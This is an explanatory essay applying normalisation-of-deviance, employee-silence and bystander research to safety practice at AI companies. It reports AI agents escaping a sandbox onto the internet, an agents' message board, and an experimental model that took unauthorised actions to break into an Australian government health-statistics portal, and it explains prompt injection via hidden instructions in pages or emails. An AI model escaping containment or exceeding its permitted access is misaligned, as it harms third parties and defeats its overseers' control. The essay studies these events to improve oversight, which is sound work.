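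Feynman compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan rejected the comparison because the people involved had engineering analyses behind their decisions and did not think they were gambling. The documents support Vaughan on what NASA's staff believed, but Feynman was objecting to the quality of their analysis. The erosion formula fitted the data it was based on so loosely that twice the predicted damage would not have been surprising.

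### Do AI companies show the same pattern?

Barkett and colleagues (September 2026) find four mechanisms behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. One mechanism usually stood out in those cases, but they argue that AI developers show all four at once.

On production pressure, they claim that people who urge caution at AI companies must now prove their case, as people who urged caution at NASA had to. Their sources include a 2014 book on superintelligence and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, neither of which can show how today's companies decide on releases. OpenAI's executives reportedly put the schedule first when they replied to two worried employees. That reply is better evidence because it concerns a real decision.

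The argument about false assurance is stronger in theory. Each generation of models that reaches the public without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Yet a new model is a new system, so its predecessors' record is even weaker evidence of safety than 24 flights of the same shuttle design. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which also applies disaster research to AI, describes a similar mistake at Boeing. The company told regulators that a flight-control subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, though it worked differently in the 737 MAX.

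Barkett and colleagues have no document in which an AI company cites earlier uneventful releases to justify accepting a new risk, as NASA did in its charts. Their main evidence is that standard tests of AI models have often missed worrying behaviour, and that OpenAI's agents escaped in July. This shows that tests and barriers can fail, but not how staff reasoned beforehand. OpenAI later said it had considered one incident similar to misbehaviour it had already published, which sounds more like "within experience base".

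The evidence cited for structural secrecy comes largely from safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that products had come before safety. Such resignations show a disagreement about priorities, but not that information failed to reach leaders. Jan Leike, one of the researchers named, was an executive at OpenAI, so its leaders had presumably heard his views.

Barkett and colleagues' comparison between Boeing and AI companies is closer on oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that America's aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI companies write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. But "erosion" is the wrong word for AI, which never had strict independent oversight. They themselves call the existing arrangements embryonic.

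All three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often the four mechanisms lead to one. That would require counting how many organisations with the mechanisms came to no harm. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of normalisation in every industry. They take this as support for their argument, but it also suggests that many organisations live with these mechanisms for years without a catastrophe. If so, finding the mechanisms at an AI company is weak evidence of how near a catastrophe is.

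Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that the resignations and revised safety policies would also fit organisations that were learning under difficult conditions. They add that the full record of normalisation becomes available only after a disaster. They also concede that AI developers are much more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing was at a similar stage. Finally, they note that engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, while it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is a warning at all.

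They also propose that researchers distinguish normalisation from learning by collecting every version of the companies' safety policies and comparing the dates of changes with outside events. Rules that loosen after a competitor's release would suggest normalisation, while changes made in response to new safety findings would suggest learning. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face break-in would be evidence of learning if the new rules are stricter in practice. But a single revision is weak evidence, and a company can always cite a safety reason for a change it wanted for commercial reasons.

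### Accepting known weaknesses in AI agents

A narrower version of the argument, about products already in use, is easier to test. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He applies Vaughan's term to a growing over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents.

Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, a known weakness in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow them as if they came from its user, and no vendor can promise that it will always resist. Companies nevertheless let agents take consequential actions based on model output, and because this usually goes well, they become less careful or drop human checks. Rehberger says they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.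 In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post recommending the essay, Willison (2025) worries that perhaps nobody will care until prompt injection causes serious and well-publicised economic harm.

Past success is an even poorer guide here than it was for the shuttle. The calculation for 24 flights assumed that the risk stayed the same, but attackers choose when to act, and they have more reason to try once agents handle money or private files, so a year without incidents may mean only that agents were not yet worth attacking.

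Rehberger bases his argument on what he sees companies doing and does not measure how many have removed safeguards or how quickly. Accepting a known weakness can also be sensible. A firm might let an agent sort its newsletters, knowing that a hidden instruction could at worst misfile a few. The O-ring record suggests that the reasons given for renewing such a choice can help distinguish it from normalisation. If the firm later connects the same agent to its payroll, it needs new evidence about what an attack could do. Pointing out that nothing happened to the newsletters would repeat NASA's mistake of citing the previous review.

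### Whether a young field has a standard to depart from

Deviance implies a norm, and AI companies have few settled ones. Aviation built up its rules over decades, often after crashes, while AI developers are writing theirs as they release products. A critic could therefore say that Vaughan's theory does not apply, because people cannot drift away from a standard that does not exist. Barkett and colleagues agree that the industry lacks a mature standard, but conclude more pessimistically that whatever it does becomes the baseline, so practices that would look deviant elsewhere pass as normal from the start. That may be true, but a low initial standard is a different problem from the gradual decline that Vaughan describes.

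Sidney Dekker's theory, in *Drift into Failure* (2011), fits a young field more easily because it does not depend on a formal standard or an official act of acceptance. He describes organisations under competitive pressure moving towards the edge of safe operation in small steps, each of which makes the next easier to justify. *Conditions, Not Causes*, a blog post that applies the idea to AI agents, stresses that every step looks reasonable to the people taking it. In its example, a team adopts an agent, the early results are good, and confidence grows without anyone making a single large decision. The blogger says that the example is imagined and that the extension of Dekker's work is his own, so the post illustrates the theory without testing it. A weakness of the theory is that almost any series of changes that ends badly can look like drift afterwards.

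Willison has described a small case in his own work. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* compares two of his statements. In the first, he gave a "golden rule" for serious software that he would not add code written by an AI model unless he could explain exactly what it did. About a year later, he admitted that as coding agents had become more reliable, he had stopped reviewing every line they wrote, even for software in live use. His standard was clear, though recent and personal, and he relaxed it after good results. He may have been right to do so, if the agents had improved as much as he thought. But his reason was that they had been working well, which was also true of the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster.

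Some standards also come from outside AI. Computer security experts have long held that a program should not let untrusted input trigger sensitive actions, and Rehberger complains that companies make an exception for language models. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the assumption that AI is so new that it needs an entirely new approach to safety. They think developers could adopt much of what other dangerous industries have learned about managing people and organisations as well as machines.

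Even without an industry standard, a company has expectations of its own designs. NASA had no rule for how much hot gas could erode an O-ring, because its engineers had not expected any erosion. Feynman treated the first erosion as a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint. Similarly, when an agent got out of its sandbox and onto the internet, this was a departure from OpenAI's own design, whether or not other developers would have tolerated it.

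## Staff silence: why people who notice a risk do not report it

Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice-president about his fears over the O-rings, but many people who notice a danger never report it. Researchers use the term "employee silence" for withholding a concern from people who could act on it, and "employee voice" for telling them. Silence in this sense includes complaining only to friends who have no authority over the problem, but not failing to notice it.

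When staff stay silent, a warning stops at reporting, the second of the five steps. Silence leaves few traces because people don't record their decisions not to report. Researchers therefore rely heavily on asking people to recall such decisions or to say what they would do in hypothetical situations.

### Fear, futility and doubt

Suppose a tester reads an AI model's logs and sees that the model opened a file it had no reason to open. She might say nothing because her manager has promised the release for Friday and she expects trouble if she delays it, or because she reported two similar oddities last month and never heard back. She might also doubt that she has understood the log, since the file could be part of the test and a more experienced colleague might see that at once.

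In *Employee Silence Motives* (2013), the management researcher Chad Brinsfield developed questionnaires to measure why people hold back, and found six motives. Three were fear, futility and doubt about one's own judgement, which he called defensive, ineffectual and diffident silence. The others were protecting a relationship, not caring, and wanting to do harm.

The motive matters because a remedy for one can leave the others untouched. The pairings below follow from the reasoning above, not from trials.

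| Why the employee stays silent | What could help | What would probably miss the point |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the consequences | Protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting | Telling staff that every report counts |
| Belief that nothing will change | A named person who must answer each report with reasons | An anonymous inbox that nobody answers |
| Doubt about one's own judgement | A colleague to ask informally, a low threshold for reporting | Legal protection for whistleblowers |

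In practice, these motives overlap. The tester who doubts her reading of the log may also fear looking foolish in front of the team. Surveys may undercount fear, because people may find it easier to tell a researcher that nothing would have changed than to admit they were scared.

### How silence spreads through an organisation

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that silence can belong to a whole organisation, not just to its timid members. Their paper is theoretical and contains no new data. In their theory, silence starts with managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to centralise decisions and give staff no regular way to send criticism upwards. Employees compare experiences and come to share the beliefs that speaking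 up is dangerous and that it isn't worth the effort. Morrison and Milliken called this a climate of silence, which newcomers can pick up from colleagues without ever having raised a concern.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), by Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin, drew on interviews with 40 employees. Of these, 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as negative, which could damage relationships they valued. Some mentioned retaliation, and some thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. The 85 per cent figure is the share of interviewees who had ever kept quiet, not the share of concerns that go unreported. It would include an employee who raised 50 problems and kept quiet about one.

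James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the beliefs behind such decisions in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), a series of four studies that began with interviews at a large high-technology company. They identified five unspoken rules:

- Criticising a procedure may offend the boss who designed it.
- Don't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
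- Speaking up harms your career.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly reported more silence, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for personality and working conditions. People bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, and probably from school and family, so they persist even under a friendly new manager.

The rule about solid data is the least suited to AI testing. A researcher who tries to reproduce an odd result before mentioning it is doing good science. But a model may not behave the same way twice, and an agent that has found a way out of its test environment can keep acting while the researcher repeats the experiment. Researchers who follow the rule delay reporting when they are unsure, without feeling that they have kept a secret.

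### Why a better team may report more errors

Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded error rates in units whose nurses thought well of their managers and of their relationships with colleagues (*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, 1996). She had expected better teams to make fewer errors. The recorded rates differed about tenfold between units.

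Edmondson's explanation was that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error counts, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people talked. His ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. But the study covered only eight units and could not establish how many errors each had really made.

The number of reports equals the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report, so a safer team can look worse. If one team has 100 problems and reports 20 per cent of them, its managers see 20. If another has 50 problems and reports 80 per cent, its managers see 40.

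A manager can mistake staff silence for good performance. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said he had not noticed any ethical problems near or after a launch, and that because the company was well managed, "issues like that rarely surface". But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

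At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. An AI company that paid bonuses for launches without safety incidents would run the same risk.

A count of staff reports is more useful when managers can compare it with a count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up. If automated monitoring finds 30 cases in which agents left their permitted environment, and staff independently reported 10 of them, managers have a rough idea of how much goes unreported. Without such a comparison, OpenAI's new internal reporting process will be hard to judge from its totals. A successful process should produce more reports at first, and an outsider could mistake the rise for a decline in safety.

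### Experiments on bad news

Interviews can't show that a particular condition causes silence, because people who keep quiet may differ in many other ways from those who speak up. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning conditions at random. Laboratory work around 1970 had shown that people are slower to pass on bad news than good news, which psychologists called the mum effect. Jeff Smith, Mark Keil and colleagues applied the idea to software projects, where programmers often know that a project is failing months before executives do.

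In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001), Smith, Keil and Gordon Depledge asked participants to play a member of a troubled project. They varied how much harm a failure would do and whether somebody on the project had behaved improperly. Both factors affected participants' willingness to report through a series of judgements. Participants first judged whether somebody ought to report the project's condition, then whether it was their own job, and then whether they would do it. A person can therefore agree that management should know and still stay quiet because they think reporting is someone else's responsibility.

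A later experiment, *Why Didn't Somebody Tell Me?* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2004), found that participants were more willing to report bad news when the organisation's climate welcomed reporting. They were also more willing when the news would have been hard to hide. This gives companies a reason to keep shared logs, since employees gain less by withholding something that others can look up.

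These experiments identify causes better than interviews do, but participants only said what they would do on an invented project, with no salary or visa at stake. People generally like to think of themselves as honest, so the experiments probably overstate how many would report in real life. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the overall share of participants who said they would report.

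### Psychological safety

Edmondson's hospital study led her to the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, asking a basic question or challenging the boss. A team with psychological safety can still argue fiercely and hold its members to high standards.

The main meta-analysis, *Psychological Safety* (2017) by Lance Frazier and colleagues, pools the results of earlier studies, covering 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Psychological safety was associated with more information sharing, more learning behaviour (such as seeking feedback and discussing errors) and better performance.

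In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan pooled earlier studies, added new ones, and found that voice and silence are only weakly related. An employee can offer many suggestions and still withhold a concern she is afraid to raise. Psychological safety was more closely related to silence, while the belief that one could make a difference was more closely related to voice. This is some of the best support for treating fear and futility as separate problems. If a company makes its staff feel safe but they still think management will ignore them, fewer may stay silent out of fear, but not many more may offer suggestions.

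Most of this evidence is correlational, and much of it comes from employees who rated both their team and their own behaviour in the same questionnaire, so a cheerful respondent may have rated everything highly. The influence can also run the other way, because people who speak up and get a decent hearing come to feel safe. Pooling 136 samples reduces random error but does not remove a bias that most of them share. The research makes it likely that psychological safety helps people report, but it doesn't show how many more warnings a company would receive if it trained its managers.

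At the National Academies workshop, Edmondson advised leaders to make risk an ordinary topic of conversation, encourage questions, and show appreciation for negative as well as positive feedback. This would mainly help employees who stay silent out of fear or doubt. Employees who have stopped reporting because nothing happens need to see that reports lead to action.

### Software engineers and AI ethics staff

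Studies of technology workers, mostly outside the frontier AI companies, describe all these motives in more detail. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software practitioners whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance, so few of the cases resemble a model escaping from a test.

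Interviewees were more likely to see speaking up as pointless when their concern called more of the business into question. One found a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, and the company investigated eagerly because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. Another worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself. Raising that would have meant asking the founders to close the company, so he concluded that "it's not really a concern you can raise". On this evidence, a tester at an AI company should find it much easier to report a bug in a safety filter than to say that the company should not build the next model.

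Fear was often about money. Respondents mentioned having families to support, and said that savings had made it easier to act. An interviewee said that Indian engineers on American work visas often have very little time to find another job before they must leave the country, so they take whatever is available. Some feared bad references. One person who raised a concern in the aid sector was told by a director that the sector was small and that the person's career in it was more or less over.

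One engineer in the study did speak up. He had to build a feature that rounded off the coordinates of houses, which he thought would wrongly deny some people flood insurance. He proposed a fix, but the client told him she didn't care and his manager threatened to fire him, so he resigned. The experience made him less likely to raise concerns again, even at companies that had no part in it. He tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that he could leave more easily if somebody asked him to do something unethical.

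Other respondents objected without telling anyone. One deliberately did poor work on a system for getting past spam filters, and another only pretended to complete a task. Their employers may never have learned that they objected.

Widder and colleagues also found that a pleasant workplace could make it harder to raise a concern. Several respondents said this of a friendly boss or attempts at bonding, and an interviewee said remote work had helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Others found trust and easy access to executives helpful. The difference fits Edmondson's definition of psychological safety, which a friendly team does not meet if nobody wants to spoil the mood.

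Ali and colleagues studied people whose job is to raise problems and who should therefore be the least likely to stay silent. Most of the 25 interviewees worked, or had worked, on responsible-AI initiatives at technology companies. Product teams were usually polite to them, but few of the interviewees had the authority to delay a launch. One said that calling loudly for more brakes was risky and "not built into the process". Another had started his company's AI ethics work and then left it. He expected to be the one to spot a late problem and have to blow the whistle without protection, and he thought the job put that pressure on people too junior to carry it.

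Frequent reorganisations made things worse, because ethics staff who relied on personal relationships to get a hearing had to rebuild them after each one. One intern had three bosses in three months. Some staff adapted their language. One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead told teams that she wanted to help them make a better product. But a manager who has heard only about a quality issue may reasonably decide that it can wait.

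Staff who believe that a report will achieve nothing are sometimes right. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that were never carried out. Employees with that experience have already spoken up, so a campaign encouraging them to do so would target the wrong people.

The people with the strongest reasons to stay silent are the most likely to be missing from both studies. Widder and colleagues say that their respondents selected themselves, so the results can't show how common any concern is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined to take part because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. Four of those who did take part refused to be recorded.

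In a larger survey, researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo questioned 421 software developers in 2024. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. The regret suggests that many had concerns, but not whether they told anyone. Developers who would build such a feature might still raise concerns about it.

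Staff who seem to be keeping quiet about a risk have sometimes not noticed it. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

### How much is known about frontier AI companies

For a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), some employees privately described a lax approach to safety or inadequate measures to contain a future system. Many believed that they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public.

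An employee with that last motive keeps quiet now because she expects to be useful later. This is not quite fear, and it is the opposite of futility. It can be a sensible choice, but she could keep putting off speaking up indefinitely, because there will always be a more important decision ahead. It is also unclear from the Gladstone interviews whether these employees had already told their own managers. If they had, they were silent only towards the public.

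In a Movchan Agency survey reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity.

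The headline of 82 per cent staying silent "on safety" overstates the result, because the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy. Somebody who let an inflated sales claim pass would count. The question asked only about silence because speaking up felt risky, which makes fear the only reason counted and leaves out people who thought speaking up was useless or doubted themselves. "AI workers" also covers far more people than the staff of frontier developers. The agency published the survey on its own blog, and the number is too weak to support a claim about OpenAI or Anthropic.

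AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, has developed a more targeted survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about barriers to speaking up and how companies assess concerns, and AIWI says it will publish a report. Such research is hard because researchers need to know something about respondents to trust their answers, even when respondents are afraid to reveal anything. AIWI advises people to use a personal device on a private network, and includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer, to keep impostors out. On the survey page, AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but further down it says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to detect bad faith.

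AIWI's earlier interviews with insiders, described in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, suggest that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting systems. AIWI campaigns for better systems, so it has an interest in this finding, but not knowing the procedure is at least a plausible fourth reason for silence, and the easiest to fix.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written safety policies and gave 90 per cent for speak-up culture to both Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic promised an anonymous route for reporting breaches of its policy, protection from retaliation, and limits on non-disparagement agreements. G42 earned its score largely for saying that it would establish clearly defined channels. The scores don't measure whether anyone used the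 channels. Anthropic's promises also mainly address employees' fear of reporting. An employee who has seen something strange that breaks no rule may not think it belongs in a channel for policy breaches.

There is also a good deal of evidence that staff at frontier companies do voice their concerns. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, a colleague wrote in a group chat that it was "what we've all been saying". In the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which drew on a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on debates inside the two companies over whether to stop releasing, or even training, new frontier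 models. Employees of several frontier companies thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Some staff speak on camera under their own names. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the group is unrepresentative, with too many people from safety teams and too many who agreed because they had something to say. Journalists' sources have the same bias because reporters hear from people who talk, just as the Movchan survey publicised people who stayed silent.

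The two bodies of evidence may not conflict, because they concern different kinds of speech. At these companies, it has become normal to worry aloud about where AI is heading, and even chief executives do it. Telling a manager that this week's test looks wrong is more personal, because it names a project and the colleagues who run it. They may miss a deadline as a result, and the concern may turn out to be mistaken. An employee could sign a letter calling for a global pause and still hesitate to make such a report. The research on silence is mostly about these smaller, more personal reports, which were also the kind needed in the case of the agents' message board at OpenAI.

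## Diffusion of responsibility: when several people know and none acts

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less duty to act when others could act too. It can keep people from reporting a danger even when they are not afraid and expect a report to be useful. One test is whether an employee who stayed silent would have reported the danger if nobody else had known about it. If not, the cause was something else, such as fear or a sense of futility.

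Diffusion of responsibility resembles what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Diffusion of responsibility differs in that it concerns how people behave before there is an outcome to blame anyone for.

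Failure to report a known risk and difficulty in assigning blame can each occur without the other. If ten engineers read the same alert and none of them calls a manager, an inquiry can easily find ten people who knew. If 50 people each build a harmless-looking part of a system that later injures someone, blame is hard to assign even though no witness held anything back.

Writers on AI often use similar words for both problems. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) uses "diffused responsibility" for a situation in which several teams and companies develop an AI system and each can plausibly blame another for the harm. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes roles, teams and levels of management sharing responsibility until nobody is answerable. Both papers describe something closer to Thompson's problem. But the two problems can worsen each other, since an employee who expects to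 escape blame has one less reason to act.

### What the bystander experiments found

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic test of diffusion of responsibility. Students sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. Each believed that one, two or five other students were taking part, but the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, stammering and asking for help. Darley and Latané measured whether and how quickly the real participant left the room to tell the experimenter.

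The last column of the table is calculated from their results, assuming that everyone in the group could hear the seizure and decided independently.

| People who could help, including the participant | Participants who reported before the seizure ended | Participants who ever reported | Chance that at least one person reports before the seizure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 85% | 86% |
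| 5 | 31% | 62% | 84% |

Each participant became much less likely to help as the group grew, but there were also more potential helpers, so the victim's chance of getting help from at least one of them stayed almost the same. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that individuals feel less responsible in a group, but it does not indicate that a victim is worse off with five witnesses than with one.

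The participants who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. They were also not copying anyone's calm, because they could not hear how the others were reacting.

The same two psychologists ran another experiment in which participants could see each other (*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). Smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75 per cent reported it. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups of three strangers. If the students had acted independently, somebody should have reported the smoke in about 98 per cent of groups.

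In that experiment, the group was less likely to raise the alarm than one person alone. Students who saw two others carry on writing tended to decide that the smoke was harmless, an effect known as pluralistic ignorance. Because the group misread the danger, a stronger sense of duty might not have helped. Engineers who see colleagues ignore a strange log entry could make the same mistake.

*The Bystander-Effect* (2011), a meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker when the bystanders were not strangers and when the emergency was dangerous, perhaps because dangerous emergencies are easier to recognise.

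People can be much more likely to get help in real emergencies than in laboratory experiments. Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera recordings of 219 public arguments and assaults in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town for *Would I Be Helped?* (2020). At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and an intervention was more likely when more people were present. The researchers counted even a calming gesture as an intervention, and a street fight is hard to misinterpret. The result does not contradict the seizure experiment, because the chance that at least one person helps may rise with the size of the crowd even if each person becomes less likely to step in.

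### From strangers to colleagues

Insiya Hussain and colleagues looked for the same effect at work in *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019), using experiments and a survey at a large American company. Employees felt less responsible for telling a manager about an issue when they thought their colleagues knew about it too. The effect was stronger when those colleagues got on well with the manager, presumably because employees then expected one of them to mention it. A manager may therefore never hear about a problem that everyone on the team complains about.

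Colleagues do have advantages over strangers. They can ask each other who has reported a problem, and they will still have to work together if it goes wrong. But an odd result in an AI test is rarely as clear as a man calling for help, and nobody needs to decide within two minutes. Each engineer can wait until tomorrow to see whether someone else speaks up. When a warning appears in a chat channel with 200 members, each member can see that 199 others could deal with it.

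Organisations also give people duties, which strangers in an experiment lack, so an engineer on call for an alert is not a bystander. Diffusion therefore does not explain well why OpenAI decided on 27 June to let its hacking test continue, because on-call staff investigated the alert and gave advice. It could explain why word of the agents' message board did not spread in May, if the team that noticed it assumed that the security team already knew.

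### The volunteer's dilemma

Waiting for someone else to report can be rational for each person but bad for the group. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed this with a simple game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

Suppose N employees have noticed the same problem. Anyone who reports it loses c, perhaps in time and awkwardness. If at least one of them reports, each employee gains b, which is larger than c. An employee who reports therefore ends up with b − c, whatever the others do. If she stays silent, she gets b if at least one colleague reports and nothing if none does.

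Let q be the probability that any one employee stays silent. All of her N − 1 colleagues stay silent with probability q^(N−1), so her own silence is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If reporting were worth more than silence, everyone would report, and then each would prefer to leave it to the others. If silence were worth more, nobody would report, and then each would prefer to do it herself. When everyone behaves alike, the game settles where the two are equal:

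b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so each employee stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). All N stay silent with probability q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows these probabilities when the burden of reporting is a fifth of its benefit (c/b = 0.2).

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
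| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

An employee will take on the burden of reporting only if the risk that nobody else will report is high enough. In this example, that risk is 20 per cent however many colleagues she has. The chance that nobody at all reports is below 20 per cent because she might report herself, but only slightly below it in a large group, where she rarely does. Reducing the burden of reporting helps at every group size. Halving it would cut the chance that none of ten witnesses reports from 17 to 8 per cent.

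Diekmann's result assumes that everybody has noticed the danger, knows how many others have, and has the same amount to lose by reporting and to gain if anyone reports. It also assumes that they decide at the same time without talking to each other, that one report is enough to solve the problem, and that nobody gets credit for reporting or feels guilty about staying silent. Most of these assumptions don't hold among real colleagues. They can talk, for example, and in many organisations a second report makes a manager take the first more seriously.

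Experiments support only half of the prediction. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith had people play the game for money. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann predicted, but the chance that nobody volunteered fell. The experimenters attribute this to a small amount of randomness in people's choices, which means that in a large enough group somebody volunteers even when it is against their calculated interest. The 17 per cent figure is therefore best taken as a warning that extra witnesses may add little protection, rather than as a forecast for a team of ten.

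In theory, naming one person as responsible reduces the chance of total silence to zero. If everyone expects Maria to report, she gets b − c by reporting and nothing by staying silent, so she reports and the others can safely stay silent. In practice, Maria may be ill or face a personal cost greater than b. If she misses one problem in ten and everyone else relies on her completely, the failure rate is 10 per cent. That is lower than the 17 per cent for ten witnesses with no named person, but higher than the 4 per cent for two.

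### How divided AI work adds to the problem

The bystanders in these experiments all face the same emergency. AI developers more often work in a chain, where one group collects the data, another trains the model, a third builds a product with it, and a customer uses the product. Each can believe that someone earlier or later in the chain is responsible for dealing with a danger.

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus described this diffusion of responsibility in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), which drew on interviews with 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. They asked about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines, such as how a system might cause harm. Many engineers thought answering those questions was outside their power, ability or responsibility.

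Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts that people can reuse without knowing how they work inside. Modularity is very useful, because programmers would get much less done if they had to understand every component. But it also encourages engineers to feel responsible only for their own module. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the interviews as showing that people answered only for the components under their direct control and could ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

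Kroll and colleagues point out that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components interact. An engineer whose own component works can therefore be wrong to think the system is safe. If each team checks only its own component, no team is responsible for examining the interactions.

An engineer who does not know how a customer will use her code has no danger to report, so her silence is not diffusion of responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that uses an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons; they may not realise that they have created a risk; or the risk may appear only when technologies from different suppliers work together. In the last two cases possibly nobody knows of the risk, so encouraging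 people to take responsibility would not produce a warning until someone had tested the whole system.

The interviews are also limited evidence about escalation. The engineers discussed harm in general, and an engineer who thinks fairness is the customer's concern might still report a model immediately if she saw it attacking another company. A frontier developer also does much more of the work itself, although it too separates research, testing, infrastructure and security, and the message board at OpenAI involved all four.

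### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

OpenAI's late warning to the Australian government at first looks like a clear example of diffusion. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of its experimental models broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with aggregate figures from the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had been asked to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble getting the information, it took unauthorised actions to reach non-public material. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read individual patients' records.

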